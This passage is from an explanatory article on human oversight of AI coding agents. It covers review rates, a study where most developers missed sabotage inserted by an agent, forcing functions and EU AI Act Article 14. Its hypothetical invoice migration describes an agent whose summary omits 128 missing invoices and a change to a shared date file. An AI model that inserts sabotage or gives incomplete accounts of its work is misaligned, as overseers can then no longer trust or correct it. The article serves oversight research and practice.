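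The percentages make it look as if people were reviewing less, but the number of pull requests had tripled. If the percentages and the volume start from the same period, the number that received a human comment rose by a factor of

3.1 × 0.21 / 0.39 ≈ 1.7

and the number that no person reviewed rose by a factor of

3.1 × 0.32 / 0.11 ≈ 9

Reviewers as a group commented on more code than before but still fell far behind. Approvals without comments don't show how much attention reviewers paid, since they can also follow a careful reading, so it would be unfair to call this complacency.

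He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones did not rise, and after AI-written code was merged, the developer who submitted it was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. These measures miss service failures, undiscovered faults and code that is hard to maintain. The company had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects, so other companies may see smaller increases in output.

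*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with AI projects. Pull requests with traceable AI use were typically about eight percentage points less likely to get a human review than other pull requests. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few very productive people probably account for it. For developers who run fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before any detectable AI use, so agents can't explain all of the shortfall.

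People can miss serious problems even when they review the code. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice sabotage that an agent had inserted. Even with explicit warnings on the screen, 56% accepted the malicious code.

Reviewers also increasingly use AI to review code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 79% of developers used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes deserved their attention. This is a sensible way to cope with the volume, but a reviewer who checks only what the AI flags will tend to miss the problems it misses.

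Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed took other shortcuts, treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, or the agent's plan as a record of what it had done. A plan describes work that hasn't happened yet, so it can serve as an expected value, but someone has to compare it with the actual changes.

### A check every 30 minutes

The following example is hypothetical, and its procedure is untested. A company wants an agent to move eight years of invoices from an old database to a new one. The invoice format changed every year, so the agent has to write a separate import program for each year. The supervisor expects each year's work to take half an hour and cost $6. Before the agent starts, she counts each year's invoices in the old database.

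Every 30 minutes, she writes down what should be finished, which files should have changed and what the work should have cost. Only then does she look at the database, the log of file changes and the bill. She leaves the agent's own summary until last, for the same reason that a doctor should record her finding before she sees the AI's. After 90 minutes, her notes look like this:

| Check | Written down beforehand | Found in the logs |
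|---|---|---|
| Years finished | 3 | 3 |
| Invoices in the new database | 17,640 | 17,512 |
| Files changed | 3 import programs | 3 import programs and a shared date file |
| Cost so far | $18 | $31 |

The agent has written and run the first three import programs, as reported in its summary, but 128 invoices are missing. Anyone who read only the summary would let the agent continue. The change to the date file suggests that the agent had trouble with some of the dates, and other programs may depend on that file. The supervisor stops the agent and investigates before it imports the other five years.

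Only the invoice count has a true expected value, as fuel does. The expected count comes from the old database, and nothing the agent does can change it.

The list of files is a weaker check. She can decide in advance that the agent should stay within the import folder, but it may have a good reason to change files elsewhere. In a program she didn't write, she would struggle to predict the exact files, since people leave most such decisions to the agent. The progress and cost figures are guesses based on earlier tasks. A bill of $31 may mean that the agent is repeating failed attempts, or that the $18 estimate was too low. Some qualities, such as how easy the code will be to maintain, have no figure she can write down, so somebody has to read the code.

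A computer could compare the invoice counts every minute and alert her to the first missing invoice. She would still have to choose to track invoice counts and judge whether the change to the date file was acceptable. She also needs thresholds, for example to stop the agent for any missing invoice but only ask about the cost if it is 50% over.

If each check takes four minutes, a supervisor who checks three agents every half hour will spend 40% of her time on checks. The checks also come too late to prevent damage from a single destructive command. Guarding against that requires an automatic block or a backup. The routine suits only long tasks. In Anthropic's data from early 2026, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and only about one in a thousand lasted longer than 45 minutes.

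None of the agent studies above tested a check at fixed intervals, so they provide no direct evidence that this one would help. Researchers could test it by planting lasting faults, such as the missing invoices, and comparing supervisors who write down what they expect with supervisors who read the same logs at the same times without doing so.

### Making people think before they accept

*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarizes several experiments on shorter tasks that tested whether people catch more AI mistakes when they have to stop and think. The mildest measure, explaining the AI's answer, doesn't work reliably. In five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem without help. That favours an invoice count, which takes seconds to check, over a long explanation of how the import program works.

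A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts automatic acceptance of an AI's answer, for example by making people commit to their own answer before they see it. For single decisions, such steps have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have. But three versions failed to reduce bias in a study of 373 people who judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, particularly among participants who don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

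*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which participants had to consider why an AI suggestion might be wrong. This significantly reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but participants often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. Too much interruption can also increase mental effort and worsen performance.

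People who dislike the interruptions can often turn them off. In Anthropic's data from 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with approval requests disabled. These results also come mostly from single decisions, whereas a supervisor of agents would face the same forcing step many times a day. The fall in detection after 50 approval requests suggests that the benefit could fade with repetition.

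UXmatters' *Designing for Doubt* (2026), an opinion article by a design researcher, proposes that AI tools ask users about one specific fact instead of requesting general approval. For example, before a salesperson accepts a price from an AI tool, the tool would ask whether the discount schedule behind it applies to this customer. Answering requires knowing something about the customer, so it should be harder to do by reflex. The article also suggests having people write every tenth report without AI, and tracking whether they accept the AI's confident and doubtful answers equally often. It concludes that people who do so have become complacent, but they may instead have learned that the confidence ratings mean little. The article reports no measurements of any of these ideas.

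### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act deals with human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. It requires the companies that make these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
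- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it safely.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

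Article 14 does not require checks at set intervals, written records of readings or expected values. Its most specific requirement applies to systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. In most cases, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For everything else, the amount of oversight depends on the system's risk, autonomy and setting.

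An agent that writes ordinary business software would not usually count as high-risk, but one that sorts job applications would. Its maker could comply with the rules by giving the overseer clear information, training material and a stop button. Dhanorkar and colleagues object that such rules assume oversight is feasible without examining what it looks like in practice. If an employer wanted a recruiter to read every twentieth rejected application before seeing the agent's reasons, the employer would have to write that rule.
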